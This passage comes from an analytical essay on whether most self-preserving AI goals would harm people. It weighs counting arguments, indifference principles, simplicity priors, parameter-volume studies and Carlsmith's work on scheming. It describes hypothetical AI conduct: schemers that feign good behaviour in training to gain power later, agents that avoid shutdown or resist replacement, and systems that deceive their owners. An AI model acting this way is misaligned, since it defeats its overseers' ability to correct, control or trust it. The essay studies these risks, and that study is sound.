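The k ÷ n result needs only a weak assumption, which doesn't require utilities to be independent or evenly spread. Turner and colleagues point out that independent rewards, each equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, give the maximum-entropy distribution. That is roughly the distribution that assumes least about the rewards, but k ÷ n doesn't depend on it.

We can conclude much less from symmetry when the agent has to gamble. Suppose it can either leave people in control or attempt a takeover that has a 50 per cent chance of success and ends in shutdown if it fails. The three distributions in the table are all symmetric.

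| How the agent values the three outcomes | Goals that favour the attempt |
|---|---|
| Independently, with every utility from 0 to 1 equally likely | 50% |
| One outcome at 1 and the other two at 0 | 67% |
| One outcome at 0 and the other two at 1 | 33% |

In the second row, the agent leaves people in control only if that is the one outcome it wants. In the third row, it tries to take control only if human control is the one outcome it wants to avoid. Tarsney adds that if an agent's utilities cluster near 0 and near 1, it will mainly want the power to avoid the lower cluster, and won't care much which of the good outcomes it gets.

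The cube also contains many utility functions that represent the same goal, because halving all of an agent's utilities, or adding 0.1 to each, doesn't change what it would choose. This doesn't affect k ÷ n, but it means that volume in the cube measures utility functions rather than distinct preferences.

### How many outcomes there are

The result of the formula k ÷ n depends on which outcomes are listed. Suppose an agent can bring about any one of ten outcomes with certainty. In one it shuts down, in two it keeps running and spares people, and in seven it keeps running and harms them. The agent keeps running in nine of the ten outcomes, so under a symmetric measure 90 per cent of goals are self-preserving. Seven of those nine outcomes harm people, so 78 per cent of self-preserving goals are harmful.

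The seven harmful outcomes might be worlds in which the agent replaces cities with seven different types of factory. Someone who doesn't care about factory types could count them as one outcome. The two harmless outcomes might be worlds in which the agent builds its factories on the Moon or on Mars. Someone interested in craters could split each of these into 350 outcomes, one for each possible site.

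| Description | Shutdown | Spares people | Harms people | Self-preserving goals | Harmful share of these |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original list | 1 | 2 | 7 | 90% | 78% |
| Factory types merged | 1 | 2 | 1 | 75% | 33% |
| Craters listed separately | 1 | 700 | 7 | 99.9% | 1% |

The agent can do the same things in all three rows. The share falls from 78 per cent to 1 per cent because we applied symmetry to a different list each time.

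Listing only the differences that matter to the agent assumes something about what the agent cares about, as with Thorstad's Dreamland. If the agent always values the 350 lunar sites equally, and likewise the 350 Martian ones, they count as two outcomes and the share goes back to 78 per cent.

### Bertrand's paradox

The reasoning behind these shares is the principle of indifference, which tells us to give possibilities equal probabilities if we have no reason to favour any of them. In 1889 the mathematician Joseph Bertrand showed how easily it leads to contradictions. He drew an equilateral triangle inside a circle, with its corners on the circle, and asked how likely it is that a random chord (a straight line joining two points on the circle) is longer than a side of the triangle. We can choose the chord in at least three ways:

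- Pick two random points on the circle and join them. If one of them is at a corner of the triangle, the chord is long enough only when the other is on the third of the circle between the opposite corners. The probability is 1/3.
- Pick a random point along a radius and draw the chord that crosses the radius there at a right angle. The chord is long enough if the point is in the half of the radius nearer the centre. The probability is 1/2.
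- Pick a random point inside the circle and make it the chord's midpoint. The chord is long enough if the point is inside a circle half as wide, which has a quarter of the area. The probability is 1/4.

The post *counting arguments in ai safety* applies this to the claim that goals compatible with human survival occupy a tiny part of goal space. It argues that a set of goals can look large or small depending on how we lay out the space, just as Greenland looks almost as large as Africa on a Mercator projection.

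The weights inside a goal raise the same problem. Suppose an agent values both resources and human welfare, and we know only that neither has more than three times the weight of the other. The ratio of the resource weight to the welfare weight is then between 1/3 and 3. If every value in that range is equally likely, resources have the greater weight 75 per cent of the time. The ratio of welfare to resources has the same range, but if every value of that ratio is equally likely, resources have the greater weight only 25 per cent of the time. With the trade-off R + W = 1 from the earlier example, the agent takes everything whenever resources have the greater weight. The same information therefore gives a harmful share of either 75 or 25 per cent, depending on which ratio we assume is uniformly distributed.

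We can sometimes choose between such answers by deciding which changes to the problem shouldn't affect the answer. The physicist Edwin Jaynes imagined someone tossing straws onto a circle from far away. A distant thrower can't aim precisely, so moving or shrinking the circle slightly shouldn't affect the answer, and only the second of Bertrand's three methods passes this test. In the example of the two weights, we might require that swapping the names "resources" and "welfare" make no difference, which would give 50 per cent. But that requirement is reasonable only if we have no reason to think that agents value one more than the other, and anyone who argues about AI believes they have such a reason.

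Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reject the principle of indifference altogether. They argue that it works for coins and dice only because people make them to land on each side equally often. Even with a die, treating every resting angle as equally likely gives the wrong answer, because dice almost never end up balanced on a corner. If the only possibilities we list are that an event happens or that it doesn't, the principle gives any event a 50 per cent chance.

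One response is to refuse to give any probability. A commenter on *counting arguments in ai safety* found this absurd, and imagined a bet that pays a billion dollars if superintelligent AI doesn't kill everyone and costs one cent if it does. The commenter argued that anyone would take the bet, so everyone has an implied probability. This is partly right, but taking the bet shows only that someone puts the chance of survival above about one in 100 billion. They may still have no good reason to prefer an estimate of 30 per cent to one of 70.

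### Counting physical states

We could try to avoid choosing a description by using the most detailed one physics allows, the microstate, which specifies the exact condition of every particle in the world. Living people require very particular arrangements of particles, so only a tiny fraction of microstates contain any people. If an agent's utilities for microstates are random and independent, its favourite microstate almost certainly contains no living humans.

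A toy world of 300 switches, each either on or off, has 2³⁰⁰ microstates, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Suppose people are alive only when 40 particular switches show a particular pattern, which happens in about one microstate in a trillion. Under a symmetric measure, the highest-ranked microstate then has no people in it for all but about a trillionth of goals.

The same count applies to the agent, because a working computer is also a very particular arrangement. If it needs 30 switches in the right pattern, it exists in about one microstate in a billion. Nearly all of these goals are therefore best satisfied by a world that contains neither people nor the agent. The agent would have a reason to keep running until it had produced its favourite microstate, but usually not afterwards.

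No agent could have a typical goal of this kind, because the goal would take too much memory to store. Even if each utility is just 0 or 1, a table of independent utilities needs one bit of memory for every microstate. A world of M switches has 2ᴹ microstates, but an agent built from those switches has at most M bits. With three switches, there are 8 microstates and 256 possible tables, and three bits of memory can distinguish only 8 of those tables, or 3 per cent. With 300 switches, the agent would need about 2 × 10⁹⁰ bits but would have at most 300. Real agents can have only goals they can summarise, such as "as many paperclips as possible", and a summary gives similar utilities to huge numbers of microstates.

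Even if an agent had such a goal, it could hardly act on it, because nobody can steer the world into one exact microstate. Suppose the agent can realistically choose only between sparing people and harming them, and each act could lead to any of an enormous number of microstates. The average utility over those microstates is then almost the same for both acts. By Gallow's result for pairs of acts, half of the goals favour each act. The harmful share therefore falls from nearly 100 per cent to 50 per cent once we stop assuming that the agent can choose an exact microstate.

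Counting microstates works well for predicting how a gas behaves, because collisions constantly rearrange its particles. No similar process acts on goals, and nobody builds an agent by randomly reassigning utilities among microstates.

### Weighting goals by simplicity

A simplicity prior gives more weight to goals with shorter descriptions. Suppose we write each goal as a computer program that calculates its utility function, and let L be the length in bits of the shortest program that does so. The goal's weight is proportional to

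2^(−L)

Each extra bit in a program halves its weight. If no valid program is the beginning of another, the weights add up to a finite total even though there are infinitely many programs. This measure covers only goals that a computer could represent, unlike the measure on microstates.

The lengths depend on the programming language. Suppose that in one language a goal about paperclips takes 20 bits and a goal about human welfare takes 40. The paperclip goal then has about a million times the welfare goal's weight. A second language might have a built-in command for human welfare, so that the welfare goal takes 15 bits and the paperclip goal 25. The welfare goal then has about a thousand times the paperclip goal's weight.

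By a standard theorem, the lengths of a goal's shortest descriptions in two languages differ by at most a fixed amount, the length of a program that translates between the languages. But even a 100-bit translator, about as long as a dozen typed characters, could change a goal's weight by a factor of 10³⁰.

A commenter on *counting arguments in ai safety* suggested sampling goals in this way for AIXI, an idealised agent with unlimited computing power, and offered odds of almost a million to one against getting an agent that wants to make anime catgirls. The poster replied that there is probably no single privileged way to encode goals, but fairly conceded that some encodings look more natural than others. The commenter would surely win the bet in any language that people actually use, because it concerns one very specific goal. "Harms humans", however, describes what happens when an agent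 pursues its goal, so both very simple and very complicated goals can fit it.

Belrose and Pope add that calling a goal "simple" may not explain anything. If a goal is simple when it has a short description, and the language used gives short descriptions to likely goals, then "simple" means "likely", and we can't use our ordinary sense of simplicity to work out which goals are likely.

A simplicity prior penalises goals of harming humans as well as goals of protecting them, because both require a description of humans. People sometimes overlook this and expect the prior to favour harm because human values are complicated. Suppose it takes 30 extra bits to add "and keep humans unharmed" to a goal, and 30 to add "and harm humans". Each longer version then has about a billionth of the original's weight, so kind and hostile goals are equally rare, and nearly all the weight goes to goals that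 don't mention humans.

When we represented goals as arrows, the share that were completely indifferent to humans was zero. Under the simplicity prior, complete indifference is typical, as Soares and Yudkowsky expect. The share of goals that lead to harm then depends on what indifferent agents would do. For the four goals in the previous section, that share ranged from 0 to 75 per cent as the agents became more powerful. Some short goals also protect people without mentioning them. For example, "change as little as possible" may be much easier to write as a program than a definition of a human being.

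### When there are infinitely many outcomes

An agent might take any fraction of the Earth's land, from none to all of it. Its goal is then a function that assigns a utility to each of infinitely many outcomes, so the goal space has infinitely many dimensions instead of n.

Ordinary volume has no equivalent in such a space. The Lebesgue measure, which extends length, area and volume to any finite number of dimensions, doesn't change when we move a shape. *Prevalence* (Hunt, Sauer and Yorke, 1992) explains why no useful measure on a space of functions has this property. Suppose a ball, meaning all the functions within some distance of a central one, had a finite size. Because the space has infinitely many dimensions, we could fit infinitely many balls inside it, each a quarter as wide, without any overlap. Moving a ball doesn't change its size, so the small balls all have the same size, which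 must be zero or they would add up to more than the large ball. But in the spaces that mathematicians normally use, an endless list of balls this small is enough to cover everything, so the whole space would have a size of zero. The only alternative is a measure that gives every ball an infinite size, which can't be used to calculate shares.

Hunt and colleagues add that it doesn't help to require only that a set of size zero still has size zero after we move it. The bell curve meets this weaker condition in any finite number of dimensions, but under standard assumptions no measure does in infinitely many.

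We can still assign probabilities to functions if we accept giving some parts of the space more weight than others. A common way to do this is a Gaussian process, which gives the utilities of any finite list of outcomes a joint bell-curve distribution. The user has to specify how closely the utilities of different outcomes are related.

That choice can matter a great deal. Suppose people come to serious harm if an agent takes more than 90 per cent of the land, and that it can take whatever fraction it likes best. We compare three distributions, none of which assumes that the agent is more likely to want land than to want to avoid it:

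| How utility varies with the fraction of land taken | Goals that lead to serious harm |
|---|---|
| Independently, at 1,000 evenly spaced fractions | About 10% |
| As a continuous random walk | About 20% |
| Along a straight line with a random slope | 50% |

The second row uses Wiener measure, a Gaussian process in which each small step along the scale raises or lowers the utility by a random amount. Hunt and colleagues mention it as appropriate for some problems. A random walk tends to reach its highest point near one end, so the agent more often prefers an extreme amount of land. In the third row the best amount is always none or all. Agents prefer extremes more often when we expect utilities to vary more smoothly, and in this example one of the extremes is harmful.

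### "Almost every" without a measure

Hunt and colleagues introduced prevalence so that mathematicians could say that almost every function has some property without assigning sizes to sets of functions. To show that a set is prevalent, it is enough to find a few fixed functions such that adding random amounts of them to any starting function gives a function in the set with probability 1. *Invariant Measures in Time-Delay Coordinates for Unique Dynamical System Identification* (2024) describes this as a requirement that almost all perturbations of any function belong to the set. The functions outside a prevalent set form what Hunt and colleagues call a "shy" set.

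Goals that assign exactly equal utility to two outcomes are a simple example of a shy set. Take any goal and add a random amount of a function that raises the utility of the first outcome but not the second. At most one amount makes the two utilities equal, and the probability of drawing it is zero. In this sense, almost every goal assigns different utilities to a world with people and an otherwise identical world without them, though the difference may be extremely small and may favor either world.

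Prevalence can't settle whether most goals are harmful. If harming people is clearly the best plan for some goal, it remains the best plan after small changes to the goal's utilities. The harmful goals then include a ball of similar goals, and no shy set contains a ball. The same is true of human-compatible goals if sparing people is clearly the best plan for any of them. A set is prevalent only if its complement is shy, so neither set is prevalent. Prevalence can only identify sets that contain almost all goals or almost none, so it can't show whether 1 per cent or 99 per cent of goals are harmful.

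Even when a property holds for almost every goal, real agents may be exceptions. *Probabilistic Properties of Delay Differential Equations* (2019) lists as a known result that almost every continuous function is nowhere differentiable, which means it is too jagged to have a definite slope anywhere. If an agent's utility function for land were like this, the value it placed on land would rise and fall erratically with every square millimetre. A set is countable if its members can be written in one endless numbered list, and Hunt and colleagues show that every countable set is shy, which means that a claim about "almost every" case can ignore it. Computer programs can be listed this way, so the goals that programs can specify are a shy set. A claim could therefore be true of almost every goal but false of every goal that a computer could have.

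An older notion, genericity, can directly disagree with measure about whether a set includes nearly everything. A set is dense if it has members as close as we like to every point, and open if all points close enough to any member also belong to it. A set is generic if it contains every point shared by all the sets in some sequence of open, dense sets.

Suppose an agent gives human welfare a weight between 0 and 1. We can list all the fractions in that range and put an open interval of length 0.005 around the first, 0.0025 around the second, and so on, halving the length each time. Together the intervals cover at most 1 per cent of the range, but they form an open set that is dense because it contains every fraction. We can repeat this with intervals that cover at most 0.1 per cent, then 0.01 per cent, and so on, and keep only the weights that are in all of these sets. Those weights form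 a generic set with a total length of zero. If only agents with those weights were safe, a generic agent would be safe, but a randomly chosen one would almost certainly be dangerous.

Hunt and colleagues give several examples of this conflict that arise naturally in mathematics. The Liouville numbers, which fractions approximate unusually well, are generic but have zero length. Prevalence avoids the conflict in finite dimensions, where it agrees with Lebesgue measure. It isn't the only option, and in a later addendum they pointed readers to related work, some of which uses different notions of "almost everywhere".

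Genericity is no more informative than prevalence on the question of harm. A generic set of functions has to be dense, so the harmful goals can't be generic if some ball contains only human-compatible goals.

### What a measure has to do

Anyone who claims that most self-preserving goals are harmful needs a measure that meets several conditions:

- Listing the same outcomes in more or less detail doesn't change the share, or there is a good reason to prefer one list.
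- The measure gives weight only to goals that an agent could store and act on.
- It specifies how closely an agent's utilities for similar outcomes are related.
- The reasons for choosing it don't include the conclusion that it supports.
- If the claim is a prediction, the size of each set of goals matches how often agents with those goals would come into existence.

A measure can be precise and still fail the last condition. Like Turner, Belrose and Pope make the comparison with neural networks, but they give numbers. They consider a network learning to add two four-digit numbers. There are 100 million pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums, so the number of ways to assign an answer to every pair is finite. Researchers trained the network on 992 of the pairs. Among all the assignments that get those 992 right, the proportion that also get more than half of the other pairs right is too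 small for standard high-precision software to calculate. Yet trained networks do learn to add pairs they haven't seen. The assignments can be counted unambiguously, but training doesn't pick among them at random.

A prediction about agents is a claim about what some process will produce, so it is natural to base the measure over goals on that process. Bertrand's question has a single answer once we specify how the chord is drawn. Likewise, we could compare the positions that Tarsney's definitions of power leave unranked if we knew how agents acquire their goals.

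The philosopher Michael Huemer has proposed a compromise that keeps a limited role for indifference. As Belrose and Pope describe his view, we may treat the values of a variable as equally likely only if the variable is explanatorily fundamental, meaning that it explains the other things we are interested in rather than being explained by them. If an agent's goal were a separate component that explained everything else about its behaviour, we could perhaps treat the possible goals as equally likely. If the goal results from something else, such as the internal settings of a neural network, we would have to start with those settings instead.

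Belrose and Pope don't accept Huemer's view, and they also doubt that agents have goals in this sense. They think talk of goals is a way to classify patterns of behaviour. They discuss the philosopher Jerry Fodor's puzzle about whether a frog that snaps at flies is aiming at flies or at small black dots. We can think of any number of further aims that would lead to the same snaps, and each one adds to a count of aims without changing what the frog does. Goals could still be real, since a frog that snapped at a black plastic bead would hit a small black dot but miss out on a fly. But a measure used for prediction shouldn't give extra weight to a type of behaviour just because we can describe the goal behind it in many ways.

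The commenter who proposed the bets made the good point that, although we may not know the right space to sample from, friendly goals will be a very small fraction of almost any space we choose unless we deliberately build in a lot of specific information. The poster called this "a counting argument about counting arguments", and answered with an example from biology. Natural selection produces legs quite easily, even though a vanishingly small fraction of the possible strands of DNA that would produce an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse would produce one with legs. We don't know how hard it is to build a process that reliably produces AI that doesn't kill people.

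The example shows that a process can often produce results that make up only a tiny fraction of the possibilities, but not that friendliness is like legs, which help an animal survive and reproduce. The commenter's argument is a good reason not to expect friendly goals from a process that has nothing to do with people. The two disagreed less than they seemed to. As an illustration, the commenter put the chance that a random network would be friendly at one in 10⁹⁹⁹⁹, and the chance after the usual stages of training at perhaps 50 per cent, and said that almost all of the work is in figuring out what training does. Those figures were the first that came to mind, but if anything like them is right, the share of friendly goals in the original space hardly affects the chance of getting them after training.

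A measure based on a process can support claims only about the agents that process would produce, not about all possible agents, and it changes whenever the process changes. For example, 2 per cent of the self-preserving goals produced by one developer's process might be harmful, compared with 60 per cent of those produced by another's, even though both developers are choosing from the same space of possible goals.

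## Which goals does training make likely?

To predict what real agents will want, we need the probability that training produces each goal. If p(g) is the probability that a particular process produces an agent with goal g, the harmful share of self-preserving goals becomes

share = sum of p(g) over goals that are self-preserving and harmful ÷ sum of p(g) over all self-preserving goals

These probabilities can reverse the answer. In the first section's example with many harmful goals, 792 of the 900 self-preserving goals were harmful, or 88 per cent. If training makes each of the 108 harmless goals a hundred times as likely as each harmful one, the chance that a self-preserving goal is harmful falls to about 7 per cent. If it instead makes each harmful goal a hundred times as likely as each harmless one, the chance rises to more than 99 per cent.

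### Carlsmith's counting argument

In *Scheming AIs* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith considers AI systems that perform well in training to gain power later. He calls them schemers. A schemer understands that developers are training it and cares about something beyond the training episode, the period over which training pushes it to do well. For example, an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible over all time might behave helpfully so that its developers deploy it without changing its goal.

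Suppose developers reward an AI for the gold coins it collects in each episode. An AI could score well because it values the coins, something that nearly always goes with them, or the reward itself. Each of these goals is fairly specific. A schemer, which would collect the coins as a step towards power, could value paperclips, staples or happiness. There are therefore more possible schemers than non-schemers that score well, so training will probably produce a schemer. Carlsmith calls this the strict counting argument.

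He doesn't rely on it, because it assumes that training is equally likely to produce each individual AI that scores well. He compares this to guessing where Bob went for dinner. If Bob prefers Mexican food, the number of restaurants of each kind is a poor guide, even if there are ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one.

He also worries that the argument doesn't account for how strongly training selects among goals. Modern training usually uses gradient descent, which improves a network's score by making many small adjustments to its parameters, the numbers that determine what it does. Suppose there were 2¹⁰⁰ schemers' goals for every other goal, and each adjustment could halve the remaining goals. A hundred adjustments would then be enough to overcome the imbalance, and as Carlsmith understands it, training a very large model may take more than a million.

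But those hundred adjustments would have to favour non-schemers, and training can favour them only if schemers score worse or are harder to produce. Carlsmith argues that a schemer may perform worse because it has to work out when to cooperate and watch for chances to escape. He also argues that before an AI understands that it is in training, wanting paperclips gives it no reason to collect coins, so training will tend to remove the paperclip goal.

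Carlsmith is instead persuaded by a vaguer argument, which he calls the "hazy counting argument". There seem to be many ways for an AI to end up as a schemer, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless there is strong reason to think training avoids it. An AI might also behave well because it wants the laboratory's staff to get pay rises, but that motive is too specific to deserve the same weight. He puts the probability of scheming at about 25 per cent for a goal-directed AI that is somewhat better than humans, understands its situation and was trained by standard methods on long, varied tasks.

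Even if training usually produced schemers, we would need to know their goals to estimate what share of them would harm people. A schemer that wants happiness might treat people well once it has power, while one that wants paperclips might not.

### The same argument about overfitting

Like Turner, Belrose and Pope reply in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* that the same reasoning predicts that neural networks never generalise. A network can overfit, getting its training examples right but failing on new ones, in far more ways than it can generalise.

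The addition network from the previous section is one of many counterexamples to the argument. The argument also implies that larger networks generalise worse, because they can represent more functions and most of them are bad. But in the results that Belrose and Pope cite, wider networks usually generalise better than narrow ones and never worse.

Networks can represent the bad functions. Tom Goldstein and colleagues produced "poisoned" networks by rewarding them for doing badly on a separate set of examples. These networks got nearly all their training examples right but scored below 53 per cent on new ones, where guessing would give 50 per cent. Ordinary training produced a network that scored 98.5 per cent, even though many bad solutions were close to the path training took.

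Belrose and Pope think their reply also defeats the hazy argument, since there are "lots of ways" to overfit too. They conclude that the chance of scheming arising spontaneously is perhaps 0.1 per cent or less. That is too confident, because refuting an argument for scheming doesn't show that scheming is rare. They do give some evidence against scheming. Deep networks behave like collections of shallower ones, which would be bad at long chains of reasoning. Deep networks also tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change little, whereas a schemer has to change its behaviour sharply in response to subtle cues. The first point is weaker for models that write out their reasoning, because they can take many steps without a deeper network.

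Developers can detect overfitting by holding back some examples and testing the network on them. This doesn't work for scheming, because a schemer would have a reason to do well on those examples too, so we would expect success whether or not the AI is scheming. One commenter says that every goal is compatible with the training problems if the best way to achieve it is to give the right answers for now. The commenter thinks such reasoning is far beyond the simple game-playing agents in most experiments, and isn't sure that this is a good way to think about current language models.

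### Counting parameter settings

In the discussion of *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger objects that Belrose and Pope count functions when they should count the parameter settings that training chooses among. Many settings can compute the same function. He gives the example of fitting a program to points on a straight line. A huge number of programs draw that one line, because a short program leaves room for comments and other bits that do nothing.

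Another commenter compares a network to a computer program with one megabyte of memory, or 8 million bits. Suppose memorising the training examples takes half of those bits. The other 4 million can be anything, so 2^4,000,000 programs memorise the examples. If a simple rule that fits the same examples takes only 8,000 bits, 7,992,000 are left free, so 2^7,992,000 programs follow the rule. Programs that follow the rule are therefore overwhelmingly more common, and counting programs instead of functions correctly predicts that the network will generalise.

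We can apply this count to scheming. Suppose that specifying a non-schemer's goal takes g bits, and that the extra reasoning a schemer needs takes s bits. The schemer's goal can be whatever happens to be in the remaining memory, since almost any goal will do. If the two kinds of program have N bits to use and are otherwise alike, there are 2^(N − g) non-schemers and 2^(N − s) schemers, so the ratio of schemers to non-schemers is

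2^(g − s)

If g is 40 and s is 20, schemers are about a million times as common as non-schemers, and swapping the two numbers reverses the ratio.

A schemer's simpler goal and its extra reasoning may both make little difference in a capable AI. Carlsmith points out that schemers and non-schemers both need detailed concepts of things like honesty and human values, so a non-schemer's goal may take only a few extra bits to point to a concept the AI already has. But one of Hubinger's defenders replies that an AI powerful enough to worry about can already plan and deceive, so the disadvantage of a schemer's extra reasoning may be small as well. Carlsmith guesses that this disadvantage substantially outweighs any advantage from a simpler goal, though nobody has measured either.

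Hubinger says he has no "airtight mathematical argument" that deception is likely in neural networks, and that he used the formal model mainly to show how to count properly. A sceptical commenter asks what counting adds once the possibilities are weighted by simplicity. If a coin has landed heads 600 times in 1,000 tosses, we can be confident that its bias is close to 0.6, even though nearly all possible biases are not.

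Belrose and Pope's objection therefore works against anyone who gives every function or every goal equal weight, but it doesn't refute Hubinger's way of counting. Still, we can't conclude from Hubinger's count that schemers are common without estimates of g and s.

### How much parameter space a behaviour takes up

Chiang and colleagues proposed the volume hypothesis, the idea that training mostly finds the solutions that take up the most parameter space. They tested methods such as drawing parameters at random until a network fitted its training examples. On very simple tasks, the resulting networks generalised about as well as networks trained by gradient descent.

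*Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (Mingard and colleagues, 2020) makes a more detailed comparison, using two probabilities for each function. SGD is stochastic gradient descent, the version that makes each adjustment using a small batch of examples. The first probability is that random parameters compute the function, given that they fit all the training examples. The second is that training ends with the function, if it starts from random parameters and stops once the network makes no mistakes on those examples. If 90 per cent of the random settings that fit the examples compute one function, and 90 per cent of training runs also end with it, training works like a random draw from those settings.

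Their evidence suggests this is roughly true. Carlsmith also mentions experiments with functions that turn several yes-or-no inputs into one yes-or-no output, in which random parameters were more likely to produce simpler functions. These results offer an explanation for why networks generalise: simple functions occupy more of parameter space, and training finds functions roughly in proportion to the space they occupy.

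Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, estimated the volume of the region around a trained network's parameters where its behaviour stays almost the same. To do this, they moved away from the parameters in random directions and measured how far they could go before the network's predictions changed by more than a small amount. They weighted each point in the region by how likely it was as a starting point for training. Most random directions reach the edge quickly and miss the few in which the region extends a long way, so a simple average gives a volume that is much too small. They partly corrected for this by sampling more often in directions where the network's behaviour changes slowly.

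Scherlis and Belrose estimated that for Pythia 31M, a small language model, the chance of drawing a network that behaves like the trained one is about one in 10³⁶⁰'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰. Such a tiny probability doesn't show that training is unlikely to produce the network, because every other specific network may be just as improbable or more so. Comparing regions is more informative. An image-recognition network poisoned to generalise badly ended with a smaller region than a normal one, as the volume hypothesis predicts, but its region was larger than the normal network's earlier in training. Scherlis and Belrose don't know how close their estimates are to the true volumes, and they think the strongest version of the hypothesis, in which training draws networks exactly in proportion to volume, is probably false.

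None of this yet measures goals. Scherlis and Belrose compared Pythia's predictions on 20 passages of text, and two networks could agree on all of them but act differently when someone tried to switch them off. To measure the volume of harmful goals, we would need a test that identifies every parameter setting that gives a network such a goal, even if the network hides it. We would also need to start from a model already trained on a lot of text instead of from random parameters, because that is how developers usually train an assistant. Scherlis and Belrose suggest estimating the volume of the starting points that lead to a particular behaviour, which would be much closer to p(g). They hope their methods might eventually help to detect scheming.

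### Goals that fit the same training

Krakovna and Kramár apply the power-seeking theorems to trained agents in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023). They assume that an agent learns a goal in training, in the form of internal representations of outcomes it favours or disfavours. The training-compatible goal set contains every reward function consistent with the agent's behaviour in training. They then consider a new situation in which the agent can shut down or avoid shutdown.

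Suppose, for example, that the robot at the junction trained only in a corridor and a kitchen, so its training determines the rewards for those two places. Shutdown, the desk, the window and the bench are all new to it. If its goal gives these four states the rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4 in some order, all 24 orders fit its training equally well. As before, a very patient robot avoids shutdown in 18 of them. More training in the corridor and the kitchen wouldn't change this, because it would provide no information about the four new states.

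Krakovna and Kramár prove that, under their assumptions, one can change an agent's goal so that the agent avoids shutdown, without changing any reward it received in training. They then apply the earlier theorem within the set of goals compatible with training, and conclude that an agent whose goal is drawn uniformly from that set is likely to avoid shutdown. Thorstad's objection that permuted goals don't motivate the actual agent has less force here, because training doesn't determine which of the permuted goals the agent has. As Clark notes, the result is a proof, not an experiment, and it replaces the assumption that agents are optimal with the assumption that they learn some goal compatible with their training.

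Developers can change this result by also rewarding the robot for shutting down. If this fixes the reward for shutdown at 4, only the 6 orders with the 4 on shutdown remain, and the robot shuts down in all of them. The robot could still learn a narrower goal that fits the same training examples, such as shutting down only when someone is watching.

The result also depends on giving all compatible goals equal weight, which Belrose and Pope dispute. Equal weighting can mislead, as in the video game CoinRun, an example Krakovna and Kramár use. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the right, because "go right" had fitted its training as well as "get the coin". Placing the coin randomly in a couple of per cent of the training levels fixed the problem. A commenter on *Counting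 arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* points out that astronomically many strange goals would still have fitted those levels, but the agent learned the intended one.

Simplicity may favour "get the coin" over the strange goals, which is encouraging, but it may also favour "get the coin" over "get the coin unless someone wants to stop you". If training never includes a case where the two goals require different actions, the agent may well learn the shorter one. For the same reason, it might learn "get the coin" instead of "get the coin without hurting anyone". Krakovna and Kramár's proof covers only shutdown. Whether the agent would harm people depends on whether they are ever between it and the coin.

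### Selection on behaviour

In Redwood Research's *The behavioral selection model* (2025), Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris offer a general way to predict an AI's motives. They expect AIs to have motivations and other cognitive patterns that get selected because of the behaviour they cause. If a wish to please the user leads to high reward, training strengthens that wish. But a wish for reward, or a plan to gain power later, can lead to the same behaviour, so training can strengthen those too.

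A motive's probability after training is then roughly proportional to its probability beforehand times how strongly training favours it. The table uses invented numbers for an AI whose developers sometimes accidentally reward behaviour such as flattery. Each of ten rounds of training doubles the weight of the two motives that exploit these mistakes, relative to a sincere wish to help.

| Motive | Before | After ten rounds |
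|---|---|---|
| Helping the user | 90% | 1% |
| Getting high reward | 9% | 89% |
| Performing well to gain power later | 1% | 10% |

Selection nearly eliminates the most common motive because that motive loses reward. The other two stay at a ratio of nine to one because they produce the same behaviour. If the extra reasoning that Carlsmith expects of schemers reduced their growth by a tenth in each round, schemers would end at about 4 per cent instead of 10. If the developers rewarded only what they intended, so that all three motives did equally well, the original percentages wouldn't change.

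The difference between the last two motives matters after training. In the discussion of *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, a participant expects that an AI seeking reward or selection would more likely than not behave in deployment much as it did in training, and that its misaligned preferences would be more limited in time and resources. The participant considers misaligned schemers close to the worst case for a takeover. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Richard Ngo and colleagues, 2022) describes how training could reinforce a misaligned goal. An AI with such a goal behaves well while it expects people to penalise bad behaviour, and the high reward it gets for this reinforces the goal. Once it notices that training is over, it seeks power more directly.

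The model leaves out some things that could matter a great deal, including how an AI's motives might change when it reflects on them. A follow-up post, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, acknowledges this omission. Habryka raised the possibility that reflection could change the motives of an AI that starts out slightly kind.

Selection can continue after training ends. Dan Hendrycks argues that natural selection acts on AI systems because they vary and compete, and that companies and armies under pressure to keep up will hand over more work to them. In his view, selfish systems may persist better and so become more common. Ellen's argument was about the parts of a machine system that no longer needs people, but this selection could happen while people still choose which systems to run.

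A small difference in yearly survival rates can greatly change which systems remain. Suppose that 1 per cent of systems resist replacement and have a 99 per cent chance of surviving each year, while the others have a 90 per cent chance. After 50 years, the resistant ones would make up about 54 per cent of the survivors. Self-preserving goals would become more common, but the share of them that are harmful wouldn't necessarily rise. If people decide which systems to keep, a system may last longest by being useful and safe, as dogs have done by getting on with people. The argument for harm is stronger if systems last by deceiving their owners or making themselves too difficult to remove. Hendrycks proposes designing AIs' motives carefully, restricting what they can do and building institutions that encourage cooperation, all of which would change what gets selected.

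### Training on human text

Developers first train a language model to predict enormous amounts of text, most of it written by people. To predict this text, the model has to learn a lot about what people want and how they justify it. Later training therefore starts from a network that already represents human motives in detail. Some writers conclude that the resulting goals will probably be much more human than goals picked at random.

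Thorstad thinks a system trained on text covering nearly all areas of human knowledge is much less likely to learn the wrong goal than the agents in the best-known examples. One of those agents learned to collect keys and ignore the chests it was supposed to open with them. Another learned to chop down trees as fast as possible, and deforested new environments where trees were scarce. Thorstad also asked GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up its research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

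*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* criticizes Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that AIs trained by something like current methods would be fundamentally alien and would kill everyone as a side effect. It objects that they support this claim with an analogy to evolution instead of a testable theory. The objection is fair, but the human-text argument needs evidence too, because a model can predict what a murderer or a kind person would say without sharing that person's motives.

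If training did mostly produce human-like motives, that would suggest that relatively few of the resulting goals lead to serious harm, because most people stay alive without seriously harming anyone. But people have only human abilities, so they depend on one another and can expect to be punished for serious harm. An AI with the same mixture of motives might have neither constraint.

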